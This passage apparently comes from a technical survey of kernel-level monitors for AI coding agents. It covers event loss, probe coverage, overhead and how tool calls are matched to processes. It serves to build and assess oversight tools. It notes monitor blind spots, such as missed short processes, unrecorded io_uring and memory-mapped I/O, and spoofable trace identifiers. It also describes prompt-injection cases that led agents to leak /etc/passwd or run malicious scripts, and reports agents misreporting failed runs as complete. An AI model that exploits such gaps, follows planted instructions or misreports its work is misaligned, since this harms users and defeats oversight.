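| 25 ms | 36.2 ms | 50 ms | 22 | 17 |
| 50 ms | 61.4 ms | 100 ms | 18 | 21 |
| 250 ms | 262.6 ms | 500 ms | 16 | 13 |
| 500 ms | 512.8 ms | 500 ms | 30 | 30 |

With only 30 runs, most of the differences could be due to chance. The shortfall at 20 milliseconds is harder to attribute to chance, because the calculation gives a detection rate of 82%, while the 95% confidence interval for the measured rate runs from 42% to 75%. Wong and Chen note that delays in scheduling the collector can make the real gap between snapshots longer than the configured interval. The lifetime measured by the parent may also include moments before or after the child was visible to the collector.

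In the running example, pytest takes seconds and would probably appear in several snapshots. But a coding agent also runs small commands, such as listing a folder or checking the current git branch, that can finish within a few milliseconds. Polling every half second could miss nearly all of these.

The portable collector monitors files through operating-system notifications, which do not identify the process that changed a file. If the developer saves a file in an editor while the agent is working, that change appears in the same session as the agent's own changes. Wong and Chen therefore mark such observations as non-causal.

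On Linux, ExecWeave can use strace instead, which does tie supported file and network calls to a process. strace relies on `ptrace`, a system call for following another process. Houssel and colleagues consider this method inefficient because it constantly switches between the kernel and user space. Wong and Chen do not publish a controlled measurement of its overhead.

### What a missing record is worth

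When polling every 20 milliseconds, ExecWeave missed a 16-millisecond process in 12 of 30 runs, or 40%. Suppose an investigator thinks a command of that length is equally likely to have run or not, and finds no record of it. If the collector never records processes that did not run, the missing record lowers the probability that the command ran from 50% to 0.4/(1 + 0.4), or about 29%. With polling every 500 milliseconds, the collector missed the process in every run, so a missing record leaves the probability near 50%.

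A missing record is much stronger evidence that a process did not run if the process would have lasted longer. At the same 500-millisecond interval, the collector recorded all 30 child processes that slept for 500 milliseconds. Before concluding that a suspected activity did not happen, an investigator therefore needs to know how long it would have lasted and how often the collector polled. If the collector misses a process but records a similar one, the tool call can also be linked to the wrong process.

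Event-driven capture avoids the gap between snapshots, but it can also lose events. AgentSight and Agent-Warden send events to user space through a *ring buffer*, a fixed amount of memory that the kernel fills and the user-space program empties. AgentLoupe uses one for model traffic and a similar structure, a perf buffer, for process, file and network records. An eBPF program has to reserve space in a ring buffer before it writes a record, and according to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF ring buffer*, the reservation fails if too little space is left. In one special interrupt context, it can fail even when the buffer is not full.

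How often a system loses events depends on the load and on how quickly its user-space program works. Houssel and colleagues tested five provenance systems on workloads with known event counts, such as 50,000 process creations. The four systems that built graphs lost 90% to 100% of the events in most workloads. The fifth, eAudit, lost none. It wrote a compact stream of system calls, used a separate buffer for each processor core and did not build a graph.

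The event losses under those workloads show that kernel probes alone do not guarantee a complete log. The workloads were much heavier than a typical coding session, however, so they do not show that AgentSight or AgentLoupe loses events at a similar rate. Zheng and colleagues say their lineage filter helps avoid data loss, which is plausible because fewer events reach the buffer, but they give no count of lost events. Cui and colleagues found every expected link in their repeated attribution scenario, but did not report a similar check for the burst of activity on which they measured overhead.

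A monitor can at least record when its own collection fails. ExecWeave's documentation describes separate states for network collection, including "degraded", "unavailable" and "not requested". If collection was unavailable, an empty list of connections doesn't show that the agent made none. ExecWeave also records whether the agent's program succeeded separately from whether the observation was complete, since a program can finish normally while the collector misses part of what it did.

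### Activity outside the probes' coverage

A kernel-level monitor can observe any system action, from process creation to file access, but it records only the functions to which someone has attached a probe. Zheng and colleagues' claim that such monitoring leaves no system action unobserved is therefore true only of what it could record. Houssel and colleagues count 407 system calls in Linux 6.14. The three eBPF prototypes cover a small selection of these, chosen because they account for much of what an agent ordinarily does.

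Cui and colleagues state that Agent-Warden does not record *memory-mapped* input and output, in which a program accesses a file's contents as if they were part of its own memory, without a `read` or `write` call for each access. It also does not record operations through `io_uring`, a Linux interface for *asynchronous* input and output that lets a program queue requests and collect the results later. Both techniques are common, especially in databases and other programs that handle a lot of data. Agent-Warden does not yet cover pipes, shared memory or network connections, which Cui and colleagues list as future work.

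ExecWeave's strace backend covers only the process it starts and that process's descendants. Wong and Chen also exclude system calls their software does not interpret and activity the operating system does not let strace observe. AgentLoupe's probes are written for x86-64 system calls, while Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden on x86-64 and ARM64.

### Overhead figures and what they measure

All four papers report how much longer a task takes with the monitor running. The workloads differ so much that readers need to see each number alongside its workload.

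| System | Workload | Repetitions | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, original test | Claude Code explores a repository, writes code, compiles a project | 3 | 3.4%, 4.9%, 0.4% |
| AgentSight, rerun for the AgentLoupe paper | Similar tasks on another machine | 5 | 4.5%, 2.5%, 1.7% |
| AgentLoupe, label propagation off | Same as the rerun | 5 | 1.7%, 3.1%, −0.1% |
| AgentLoupe, complete | Same as the rerun | 5 | 4.5%, 8.0%, 7.7% |
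| Agent-Warden | 1,000 cycles of process and file operations | 90 | 0.2% to 3.5% |
| ExecWeave, portable collector | Short, medium and long series of file and process operations | 30, 30 and 10 pairs | 408.8%, 85.2%, 62.3% (medians) |

AgentSight's original test found a mean overhead of 2.9%, which Zheng and colleagues summarise as less than 3%, although two of the three tasks exceeded 3%. The compilation result is based on a difference of 0.32 seconds in a run of about 92 seconds. With three repetitions and no published measure of spread, that difference could easily be noise.

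AgentSight's current documentation describes the same figure as CPU overhead, but the experiment measured elapsed time. The two can differ a good deal, because a monitor may keep another processor core busy without delaying the agent. A coding agent also spends much of its time waiting for a model's reply, and the monitor can catch up during those waits.

Bao and colleagues reran AgentSight alongside their own system, again with Claude Code but using a newer version and a different model. The mean overhead was again 2.9%, but overhead fell from 4.9% to 2.5% for code writing and rose from 0.4% to 1.7% for compilation. The averages match partly by chance, since the machine and the tasks had also changed.

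This rerun is the only direct comparison between two of the prototypes, and it also measures AgentLoupe's event capture separately from its label propagation. Compilation took 23.00 seconds without a monitor, 22.97 with label propagation off and 24.78 with the complete system. Label propagation therefore accounts for nearly all of the 7.7% increase. This is plausible because a compiler starts many processes and opens many files, and AgentLoupe may have to look up or pass on a label for each one.

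Propagation added the fewest seconds to the compilation task, about 1.8 compared with nearly 5 in each of the other two tasks. Bao and colleagues write that compilation minimises the cost of propagation, but it had the largest increase of the three as a share of running time. The longer tasks are also harder to interpret, because the model may take a different number of turns from one run to the next. Some of the 5 seconds may have come from the model and the network.

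Agent-Warden's test used no model, only a repeated cycle of starting processes, running commands, and reading, writing and renaming files. On the x86-64 machine, mean running time rose by 0.2% with Warden-Hash and 1.1% with Warden-Local, and each standard deviation was larger than the mean increase. On the slower ARM64 machine, both added 3.5%. The unmonitored workload took 8.30 seconds there, so the monitor added roughly 0.3 milliseconds per cycle. This is a useful test of a busy kernel probe, but Agent-Warden does not capture prompts, so the results exclude that overhead.

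ExecWeave's percentage overhead is far higher than AgentSight's, partly because of how it was measured. Its shortest workload took 0.09 seconds without the collector and 0.47 seconds with it, including the time to start and stop the collector. The extra 0.38 seconds is more than 400% of that workload's running time, but would be about 0.3% of AgentSight's 128-second repository task.

The long workload took 2.8 seconds longer than the medium one without the collector, and 4.3 seconds longer with it. This suggests that, in addition to its fixed start-up time, the collector adds about half to the running time of this kind of work. Wong and Chen accept that their results do not support a claim of low overhead. Their test is otherwise careful, as they checked that both runs in each pair did identical work and varied which came first. They also report that storage reached 12.4 MiB for a run of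 the long workload that lasted under seven seconds.

The percentages therefore cannot be used to rank the four systems, because their baselines differ. Some baselines are dominated by a remote model and others by local file operations. The systems also do different work. AgentSight and AgentLoupe copy and store model traffic, Agent-Warden maintains labels on processes and files, and ExecWeave builds its record from repeated snapshots.

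Houssel and colleagues isolate the overhead of the probes more closely. With probes at the entry to system calls, starting 50,000 processes took 1.15% more CPU time with fentry, 1.22% more with tracepoints and 1.30% more with kprobes. Writing 50,000 files took between 8.12% and 9.10% more CPU time with the same three methods. For a given monitor, overhead can therefore depend far more on the kind of work being observed than on the choice of probe.

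They also caution against considering overhead without also considering lost events, because a monitor that records fewer events may do less work. None of the four agent papers reports how many events were lost in the runs where it measured overhead.

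## Matching a tool call to the process it started

AgentSight and ExecWeave record an agent's tool calls and the operating-system events separately and match them afterwards. The most important match is between a tool call and the first process it starts. In the running example, once a monitor has matched call 1 to process 4120, it can assign the test file, the database connection and the cache file to the same call, because they came from process 4121, which descends from 4120. If the first match is wrong, the monitor assigns all of those events to the wrong call.

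### AgentSight's three signals

Zheng and colleagues use process lineage, temporal proximity and argument matching to link model responses to system actions. Lineage shows that a process descends from the agent. Temporal proximity means that an action follows a model response within a short window, which they set at 100–500 milliseconds. Argument matching looks for text from the response, such as a command, file name or URL, in the arguments of later system calls.

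The table applies these signals to the pytest example, with invented but plausible times.

| Time after response | Event | Descends from 4100 | Within 500 ms | Text in common with the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 4120 loads the shell | Yes | Yes | The whole command |
| 30 ms | 4121 loads Python | Yes | Yes | The whole command |
| 700 ms | 4121 opens `tests/test_auth.py` | Yes | No | The file name |
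| 900 ms | 4121 connects to the database | Yes | No | None |
| 3 s | 4121 writes to `.pytest_cache` | Yes | No | None |

Only the two process starts show all three signals. The database connection and the cache file show only lineage, so AgentSight has to link them to the tool call through the process that created them. Zheng and colleagues do not explicitly describe this step, but AgentSight maintains a process tree that would support it.

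Most commands probably do much of their work after AgentSight's window has closed. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on 144 software engineering tasks, and its shell commands took 4 to 6 seconds on average.

Lineage alone can't identify which call started a process, because every command the agent runs descends from the same process. The command text often can't either, because agents repeat commands. Zheng, Yang and colleagues found three or more consecutive shell calls that ran the same test command in 28 of 33 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 108 of 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash. The longest series had 56 calls. Timing can separate these repeats when the agent waits for each result before making the next call, but if identical calls overlap, lineage, command text and timing all fail to distinguish them.

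### The claim of causation

Zheng and colleagues claim that the three signals establish causation "definitively", but they call the same step "heuristic linking" when they describe the implementation.

The stronger wording is wrong because two sub-agents can run the same test almost at once. If their responses arrive 100 milliseconds apart, each pytest process can start within half a second of both responses, so all three signals fit either pairing of responses and processes. Zheng and colleagues do not describe how AgentSight would choose between the pairings.

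The claim might still be roughly true in practice if such cases were rare. Checking that would require measuring *precision*, the share of a system's links that are correct, and *recall*, the share of the true connections that it finds. Zheng and colleagues report neither. Their evaluation consists of the overhead test and three case studies.

In one case study, an agent that was supposed to build a C project read a hidden prompt on a web page and sent the file `/etc/passwd` to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37 and recovered the chain from the web page to the outgoing connection. This is good evidence that the method can work, but the match was fairly easy because few other commands in a build would mention that file or server.

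In another case study, six coding agents worked on one repository, which is much closer to the difficult case. Zheng and colleagues report 3,153 events after merging and describe how the agents blocked each other over locked files, but they do not report how many of the events AgentSight assigned to the right agent.

Nobody has published figures on how accurately AgentSight matches tool calls to processes, but measuring this would not be hard. When agent software starts a shell, the kernel returns the new process's number, so researchers could modify an agent to log that number beside each tool call. They could then run AgentSight without access to the log and compare its matches with the logged ones. The results would probably be good for a single agent that runs one command at a time, since there is rarely another process that could be mistaken for the right one.

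### When the user has to approve the command

Many coding agents ask the user for approval before they run a command. Suppose the developer approves the pytest call eight seconds after the response containing it arrives. Process 4120 then starts about seven and a half seconds after AgentSight's window has closed.

Zheng and colleagues don't say whether a link needs all three signals. If it does, AgentSight misses this link. If lineage and matching text are enough, AgentSight can make the link, but without the signal that separates this test run from earlier runs of the same command.

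The same delay can occur without a person causing it. A model may return several tool calls in one response, and if the agent software runs them one at a time, the second command waits for the first to finish. If each command takes 4 to 6 seconds, the second process would usually start well outside the window.

A window of several minutes would cover these delays but would also include far more unrelated processes. It would be better to start the window when execution begins. Claude Code's telemetry already records the wait for permission and the execution of each tool call as separate spans, according to Anthropic's monitoring documentation. AgentSight's uprobes cannot show when execution begins, because the approval takes place inside the agent software and doesn't pass through the encrypted connection to the model.

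### ExecWeave's rule

Wong and Chen's matcher, an optional part of ExecWeave, handles ambiguity differently. It looks for every process that could fit a command and links the command to a process only if it finds exactly one. For a declared command *s*, it works as follows.

1. Parse *s*. If the parser cannot extract a program to look for, as with some shell built-ins and control syntax, record no link.
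2. Open a time window at the moment of the declaration. Close it after 3 seconds by default, or sooner if ExecWeave records the call's success or failure, or if another declaration follows with a strictly later timestamp.
3. Go through the process starts and program loads in that window, and keep those compatible with *s*.
4. Group them by process. The result is the set *K*(*s*).
5. If *K*(*s*) has exactly one member, link the tool call to that process. Otherwise, record no link.

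A process is compatible if its program name or the start of its command line matches the declaration, or if its arguments end with exactly the declared arguments. In the pytest example, process 4121 runs Python, so its program name doesn't match pytest, but its last argument is `tests/test_auth.py`, the only argument in the tool call. The shell in process 4120 received the whole command as one argument, so on the published description it should not be compatible. *K*(*s*) is then {4121}, and ExecWeave links call 1 to process 4121.

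The matcher marks this link `inferred=true` and `causal=false`. It also stores the method, the supporting events, the time difference and a score between 0.80 and 0.95. The score depends on the kind of evidence and is not the probability that the link is correct. The matcher never uses it to choose between two processes.

The test on arguments is loose. If another sub-agent runs `cat tests/test_auth.py` within the same 3 seconds, that process also ends with the right argument and becomes a candidate for the pytest call. ExecWeave would then abstain, although only one process was running pytest. The test on program names is also loose, because it treats two programs called pytest in different folders as the same. The rule also assumes that the command runs roughly as the model wrote it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines this assumption using recorded shell calls.

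Closing the window early can also cause mistakes. For example, ExecWeave might record two calls for the same test 200 milliseconds apart, and the first call's process might start 50 milliseconds after the second call is recorded. The first call's window has already closed, so ExecWeave can match this process only to the second call. If the collector misses the second call's own process, ExecWeave links the second call to the first call's process and leaves the first call with no link.

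Approval delays can also affect ExecWeave. If an integration records the declaration before the user approves the command, a process that starts eight seconds later falls outside the 3-second window. ExecWeave would then record no link, or a false one if a compatible process happened to start within that window.

### Two identical calls

A single model response might contain the pytest call twice, perhaps to check whether the failure is intermittent. ExecWeave gives both declarations the same timestamp. The agent software runs the commands at the same time. Call 1 starts process 4121 through its shell, and call 2 starts process 4123 the same way.

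Neither declaration is strictly later than the other, so neither closes the other's window. Both calls have the same candidates, {4121, 4123}, so ExecWeave doesn't match either one to a process. This omits two true connections but adds no false ones.

If the collector misses 4123, both calls have the single candidate 4121, and ExecWeave links both to it. The link for call 2 is wrong, but it has the same flags and score as the correct link for call 1. Wong and Chen call this *false uniqueness*. The matcher has only one candidate where there were really two, so the test that should prevent guesses doesn't reject the wrong link.

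ExecWeave's polling collector can miss short-lived processes, as its detection tests showed. If it detects each of the two processes independently with probability *p*, it sees both with probability *p*² and exactly one with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.6, which was the detection rate for the shortest processes at the fastest polling rate, the outcomes are:

| Processes detected | Probability | Links recorded |
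|---|---|---|
| Both | 36% | None |
| One | 48% | Two, of which one is wrong |
| Neither | 16% | None |

In this situation, half of the links that ExecWeave records are wrong, whatever the value of *p*. Improving the collector reduces the number of false links only once *p* is above 0.5. Raising *p* from 0.2 to 0.5 would produce more of them, because the collector would more often catch exactly one process. The 48% is probably too high, because the two detections are not independent. Processes that start together and run for about the same time tend to appear in the same snapshots.

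Wong and Chen do not forbid two calls from sharing a process. Such a rule would wrongly remove links when a process really does serve several calls, and it would still need a way to choose which call keeps the link. An investigator can at least treat a process with two inferred links as a warning and check whether the collector was likely to have missed something.

### Grades of evidence

ExecWeave grades each finding it derives from the graph. The grade depends on how ExecWeave obtained the *edges* (connections in the graph) that support the finding. The examples below come from the pytest run.

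| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A traced system call, with a flag marking it as causal | strace records that 4121 opened `tests/test_auth.py` |
| B | A process snapshot, with the same flag | A snapshot shows 4121 connected to port 5432 |
| C | An observation from the same session, or anything explicitly non-causal | A notification reports a change in `.pytest_cache` but not which process made it |
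| D | An inference or a heuristic | The matcher links call 1 to 4121 |
| U | Missing or unclassified evidence | A finding refers to an edge that is not in the graph |

ExecWeave checks whether an edge is inferred before it checks anything else. The edge from call 1 to process 4121 is both inferred and non-causal, so it gets D, not C. A finding takes the weakest grade among its edges. "Call 1 opened the test file" combines a D edge from the call to the process with an A edge from the process to the file, so it gets D.

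A finding that relies on the matcher to connect a tool call to an effect on the machine can therefore get no better than D. That limit is sensible given the information available to the matcher, but it means the grade is not much help in judging whether a link is correct. The correct link and the false link in the last example both get D, as would a link based on a full command line and one based only on a shared file name.

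Wong and Chen also warn that grades do not verify the source of an event. An edge can get an A whether a collector labelled it correctly or another program wrote a false label. According to the project page, ExecWeave's command-line tools include a filter that keeps only causal edges. This filter will probably remove the matcher's links, leaving the tool calls and the processes as separate parts of the graph.

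### What the negative controls found

Wong and Chen tested the matcher on artificial event streams in which they had decided which process belonged to which call. They call these tests *negative controls* because they are meant to check when the matcher should not draw a link.

In the streams with several compatible processes, ExecWeave abstained as intended. A modified version that used the same parser, window and candidates, but always picked the process nearest in time when several remained, introduced false links. In another stream, Wong and Chen removed the true process and left one compatible process that the call had not started. The normal rule linked the call to that process.

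A much simpler matcher compared only the program's path and, like the full version, required a single candidate. It did equally well on all of these streams. The full version's extra checks on command lines and arguments may help with real agents, where a program such as pytest runs inside Python, but there is no evidence of this yet. They also widen the set of candidates, as the `cat` example shows, which could make the matcher miss some links.

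Wong and Chen rightly draw only limited conclusions from this. They can confirm from the streams that the program follows its rule and that the rule can fail. They cannot tell how often either kind of error would occur, because they chose how many ambiguous cases to include. Picking the nearest process would do little harm if one real call in a thousand has a rival process, but it could do a lot if agents often run the same tests in parallel.

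ExecWeave's one real run, with AutoGen, produced a graph with 60 nodes and 61 edges, including three links from agents to a process. All three led to the framework's own process, so the run did not test whether ExecWeave could find the process that a particular shell command had started.

### More links or fewer false ones

Whether a matcher should guess depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *M* be the cost of a missed link and *F* the added cost of a false one. Abstaining costs *M*. Linking to the best candidate costs nothing if it is correct, but *F* + *M* if it is not, because the record then contains a false link and still lacks the true one. If the candidate is correct with probability *p*, linking is the better choice when

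*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false link is nine times as harmful as a missed one, the matcher should link a call to a process only when the match is at least 90% likely to be correct. With two equally likely processes, each has a 50% chance of being the right one, so it is better to leave the call unlinked whenever a false link is more harmful than a missed one.

That condition surely holds for a record that might be used to blame someone. It may not hold for a developer looking for the cause of a slow build, because a wrong link wastes a few minutes, while a trace with no links is not much help. So AgentSight's ready linking and ExecWeave's sparing linking could both be reasonable for different users. But neither system provides a measured value of *p*, so nobody can tell whether a given link clears the threshold. Wong and Chen suggest that a learned matcher might find more links, but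 say it would need calibrated abstention, which amounts to supplying that missing probability.

Abstention also discards useful information. For the identical calls, ExecWeave identifies processes 4121 and 4123 as the candidates. It counts the abstention but does not store every such set of candidates in the graph. Recording that call 1 started either 4121 or 4123 would be accurate and would narrow the search from every process in the session to two.

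If both pytest calls came from the same agent, an investigator can tell which agent deleted a user account without knowing which call did it. Matching an event to a session is also far easier than matching it to a call. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent session its own container and its own copy of strace. No process outside the container can descend from the session's first process, so every event in a log must come from that session.

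King and colleagues checked this by running three sessions at a time, ten times, with a distinctive tag in each session's activity. None of the 8,240 recorded events carried another session's tag. The result is strong but fairly predictable, and it applies only to sessions, not to the separate tool calls within them. They also exclude agents that run directly on a shared machine without a wrapper, agents that were already running before the tracer started, and agents built into code editors or desktop applications.

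### Passing an identifier to the process

Matching a tool call to a process takes guesswork because the process has no record of the call that started it. The agent software has that information when it starts the shell and could pass it on.

Claude Code can already do this. Anthropic states that when tracing is active, every Bash or PowerShell command inherits an environment variable called `TRACEPARENT`. An *environment variable* is a named piece of text that a process normally passes to the processes it starts. This one identifies the span for the current tool call's execution, so the two identical pytest commands would have different values, and the shell would pass each value to Python. A monitor could read the variable when the program loads and look up the span without comparing times or command lines, so an eight-second wait for approval would not affect the match.

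Anthropic provides the variable so that programs with their own tracing can add their spans to the same trace. A kernel monitor could read the value from pytest's environment even if pytest had no tracing of its own. None of the papers on the four prototypes describes a monitor that does this. Wong and Chen mention passed-on identifiers as future work and say that agents, tools and gateways would all have to adopt them. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) goes further and requires stable action identifiers in any system meant to relate kernel traces to an agent's decisions.

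The feature in Claude Code is in beta and off by default. It also stays off if the user sends model requests through a custom address, unless another setting turns it on. In its Agent SDK guide, Anthropic warns that span names and attributes may change between releases, so a monitor that relies on them might need updates.

Environment variables are also easy to change. A program can start another one with an empty environment, which breaks the connection. A malicious script that learned the identifier of another call could pass it to its own child processes to create a false link. The method is therefore reliable for ordinary commands but weak against an agent trying to mislead the monitor. Even a correct identifier proves only which call a process belongs to. ExecWeave has a separate flag, `identity_exact`, for records that share an exact identifier, and does not treat such a match as proof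 of causation.

The kernel can hold the mark instead. AgentCgroup, by Zheng, Yang and colleagues, extends the AgentSight code and replaces the program that runs `bash -c` commands with a small wrapper, which requires no changes to the agent software. For each command, the wrapper creates a separate cgroup, moves the process into it, and removes the cgroup when the command ends. Child processes stay in their parent's cgroup unless something moves them, so every event from one command would have the same mark, including events from processes with an empty environment.

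Zheng, Yang and colleagues built this wrapper to limit memory and processor use. It solves only part of the attribution problem, because each cgroup's name contains a process number and a time but not the tool call's identifier. If an agent ran two identical pytest commands, a monitor could separate their events into two groups but could not match either group to its call. Recording `TRACEPARENT` when the wrapper creates each cgroup would make that match possible.

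Creating a cgroup for every call isn't always possible. *TideSand* (2026), a system for running many agent sandboxes on one machine, adapted AgentCgroup for a comparison but could not create separate cgroups because of how its containers started commands. It used one cgroup for the whole sandbox instead, which would link events only to a session, not to individual calls.

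## When the command that runs differs from the tool call

An identifier or a cgroup can show which process belongs to a tool call, but not whether that process did what the call specified. Argument matching relies on a command running roughly as the model wrote it. This is true of `pytest tests/test_auth.py`, which has no quotation marks, variables or wildcards for a shell to interpret, but many other commands change before they reach the program.

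*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, by Yang, Li and colleagues, divides this route into five *hops*. At each hop, one program hands the call to another, which parses it. The agent software turns the model's JSON into a command, then builds a command line that starts a shell. The shell parses the command, the operating system passes the resulting arguments to a program, and the program interprets them.

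Yang and colleagues count a call as changed only if some hop receives a different action from the one the call denotes under the tool's description. They ignore the user's goal, so if the model writes a faulty command and the shell runs it as written, the call is unchanged. A call is also unchanged if the shell expands a wildcard, since a shell tool is supposed to do that.

### Quotation marks and a second parser

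Suppose the developer wants to skip slow tests, and the model returns `pytest -k "login and not slow"`, where `-k` selects tests by name. To run this in a container, the agent software might wrap it in another shell command without escaping the quotation marks already there:

`bash -c "pytest -k "login and not slow""`

The second quotation mark now closes the first, so Bash runs `pytest -k login` and treats `and`, `not` and `slow` as extra arguments that the command never uses. The slow login tests run too, and if they pass, pytest exits with status 0. The tool call and its exit status look fine, and only the arguments in the kernel trace show the mistake.

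ExecWeave would probably record no link here, because the program is Python and its last argument is `login`, not `login and not slow`. AgentSight might still match on the word `pytest` and identify the right process, but an investigator who relied on the tool call would have the wrong command.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of one such extra parser in *QuoteBench*. They gave models 56 small Bash tasks, three quarters of which involved awkward quotation marks, line breaks or similar hazards, and checked the exact result. When they replayed the same replies inside an unescaped `bash -c "..."`, success rates fell by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points across eight model configurations. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 94.6% to 30.4%, but rose to 91.1% when they told the model about the extra parser and let it write new replies.

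Those new replies can contain extra backslashes that a shell later removes, so a command may run correctly even though its text differs from the program's arguments. Exit codes were a poor guide to failure, since 23.4% to 47.0% of failing runs exited with status 0. But Li, Zhang and colleagues chose the tasks to provoke quoting errors, so their results do not show how often ordinary calls go wrong.

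### Replaying recorded calls

Yang and colleagues looked for such changes in 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex had made on Windows during ordinary work, in 261 sessions by six developers at one company. Rerunning the commands would have been unsafe, so they replaced the program that would execute each command with a *witness*, which only reports what it received. They then started each shell as the agent software would have. For Bash, the witness is a file that Bash reads before it runs a command.

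Two commands can differ in text but mean the same thing, so one study compared the sent and received commands using the receiver's own parser. This method agreed with the human labels on all 115 labeled pairs. Plain string comparison reported a change in 15 of the 35 pairs that had none.

Of the recorded calls, 11,982 in 199 sessions were *exposed*, meaning they had features that a hop might alter. For Bash, these features were a pair of backslashes, an inline block of text (a *heredoc*) or a length of at least 1,000 characters. For PowerShell, they were certain arguments to other programs, such as those with spaces or quotation marks. The replay changed 1,199 exposed calls, which is 10.0% of them and about 2.5% of all shell calls. The changed calls came from 65 of the 199 sessions.

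| Route | Calls examined | Changed | Where the change occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows: Claude Code through Git Bash | 7,491 exposed calls | 902 | The command line that starts the shell |
| Windows: Claude Code through PowerShell | 2,407 exposed calls | 125 | The hand-over of arguments to a program |
| Windows: Codex through PowerShell | 2,084 exposed calls | 172 | The hand-over of arguments to a program |
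| Linux: nine developers, Codex and Claude Code | 4,012 calls | 0 | None |
| Linux: further Codex sessions | 161,214 calls | 0 | None |

Launching a command in Git Bash could merge pairs of backslashes or cut off a long command. These faults changed 67.0% of the exposed calls with a backslash pair and every call of 8,000 characters or more. The cut commands failed with an error, but of the 663 calls with merged backslashes that ran before the researchers introduced a repair, 535 carried out the wrong action without a reported error. PowerShell often removed quotation marks inside an argument, so `console.log("test")` could arrive as `console.log(test)`.

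The 10.0% rate may not apply to other developers. In sessions from two outside developers on Windows, the replay changed 5 of 605 exposed calls for one and 2 of 52 for the other. For the original six developers, 10.0% is a lower bound, because the replay used the shortest command line the agent software generates, and longer ones damaged some calls that the shortest one left intact.

On Linux, no command changed when the agent software passed it whole to the shell as one argument, as in the running example, which is reassuring for the eBPF prototypes. Commands did change when the software edited them first or typed them into an open shell. The agent Terminus-2 types its commands into an interactive Bash shell, where a tab triggers completion and an exclamation mark can recall an earlier command. Of 245 recorded batches of keystrokes with one of these hazards, 186 changed.

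### What the changes do to an agent's work

Yang and colleagues also built a benchmark, IEC-Bench, with six execution paths and four models (three Qwen models and Hermes-3). Two of the paths are references, one passing arguments directly as JSON and the other running commands from a file in Git Bash. The other four reproduce Claude Code's Bash tool, Qwen Code's use of the Windows shell cmd.exe, and two ways of starting PowerShell.

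The benchmark includes 67 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair need the same tool calls, but one, the hazardous task, contains text that a faulty path will alter. With only a shell tool, the models passed 38 to 46 of the 67 hazardous tasks when commands ran from a file, and 4 to 11 on the worse PowerShell path. On a separate set of 135 chains of calls, Qwen2.5-72B solved 29 more than Hermes-3 with direct JSON arguments, but 2 or 3 fewer on the PowerShell paths.

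Agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs as complete, so an agent's closing message is weak evidence that its commands worked. Error messages can also mislead. The researchers' protocol traced 306 of the 426 Bash or Python parse errors in the company's sessions to the path the command took after the agent wrote it, but each was reported to the agent as an error in its own text. The agent recovered from 162 of these by retrying.

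To attribute an error, the protocol first checks whether the model's text parses. If it doesn't, the protocol attributes the error to the model. If the text parses but is altered before it arrives, the protocol attributes the error to the path. If the text arrives intact but fails in another interpreter, as can happen when a shell command contains Python code, the protocol labels the failure *nested*. Two annotators labelled 117 failures without seeing the protocol's results, and the 102 labels they agreed on served as the reference.

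| Method | Path failures found, of 56 | Other failures wrongly blamed on the path, of 46 | Agreement beyond chance (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The protocol | 54 | 1 | 0.77 |
| String comparison | 13 | 5 | 0.09 |
| Language-model judge, whole log at once | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Language-model judge, step by step | 29 | 20 | 0.04 |

The kappa of 0.77 covers all three labels. For just the question of whether the path caused the failure, the counts in the table give a kappa of about 0.94, so most of the disagreement must be over whether an error was the model's own or nested. The test may make the protocol look somewhat better than it is, since it leaves out the 15 failures on which the annotators disagreed. The judges used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B. A stronger model might do better, but its answers would still be guesses because the agent's log does not contain the text that the shell received.

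The researchers' repair, INTACT, delivers a command in a form that the faulty hop cannot alter. For Claude Code's Bash tool, it puts the command in a file and has the shell read it. In benchmark replays, INTACT recovered 137 of 173 failures that involved a changed call. In the company's sessions, it rerouted 3,577 calls, although only 227 would otherwise have changed. For rerouted calls, a matcher can no longer match the command against the shell's arguments, which now contain a file name instead. It would have to rely on the arguments of the programs that the shell then starts.

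### Wildcards, variables and built-ins

Even when a command reaches the shell intact, the shell may change it before starting a program. If the model returns `pytest tests/test_*.py`, the shell replaces the pattern with the names of the matching files, perhaps `tests/test_auth.py` and `tests/test_users.py`. ExecWeave would then find neither the program name `pytest` nor the declared argument, and would probably record no link. The arguments at program start show which files the shell selected. The tool call doesn't, and checking the folder later may not help because files may have been added or deleted since. Variables cause the same problem, since the shell replaces `$HOME` with a path before the process receives its arguments.

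The shell runs *built-in* commands such as `cd` and `echo` itself, without starting a separate program. For `echo passed > result.txt`, the kernel trace has no process named `echo`, only the shell opening and writing `result.txt`. ExecWeave's parser declines some built-ins for this reason. A monitor that records file writes can still show that the shell, process 4120 in the running example, changed the file.

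Expansion can also start a program whose name appears to be only text in the tool call. In one QuoteBench task, a file must contain the word `date` between backticks. A naive `echo` command puts the text in double quotes, where the backticks make the shell run `date` and insert its output. The kernel trace then includes a `date` process, and process lineage correctly links it to the call. By Yang and colleagues' definition, the path changed nothing, because the command, as the model wrote it, runs `date`.

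### Scripts and build files

An agent might write a script, `check.sh`, that runs the login test and then `git commit -am "Fix login"`. It later calls `sh check.sh`. This call arrives intact and is easy to match to its process, but neither the test nor the commit appears in its text.

The commit command appears in the earlier tool call that wrote the script. A matcher based on text could therefore link the `git` process to that call, while a matcher based on process lineage would link it to the later call. Both calls contributed to the commit, so a record that allows only one link will omit one of them. With `make test`, the commands may not appear in any tool call, because they come from a build file that a colleague wrote months ago.

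*AgentSpy* (2026), which presents a system that runs agents in virtual machines and records their system calls, includes a malicious case of this kind. An instruction file told the agent to run `scripts/sync_cache.sh`. The agent's own record contained one tool call, which exited with status 0. The system log recorded what the script did, including the full arguments of the programs it started.

The arguments a program starts with don't show everything a script does. If a Python test deletes a temporary file with `os.remove`, no new program starts, and only a file event records the deletion. An investigator also can't tell from a script's name what it contained. Finding out later what was in `check.sh` when it ran requires a copy from that moment or the events that followed.

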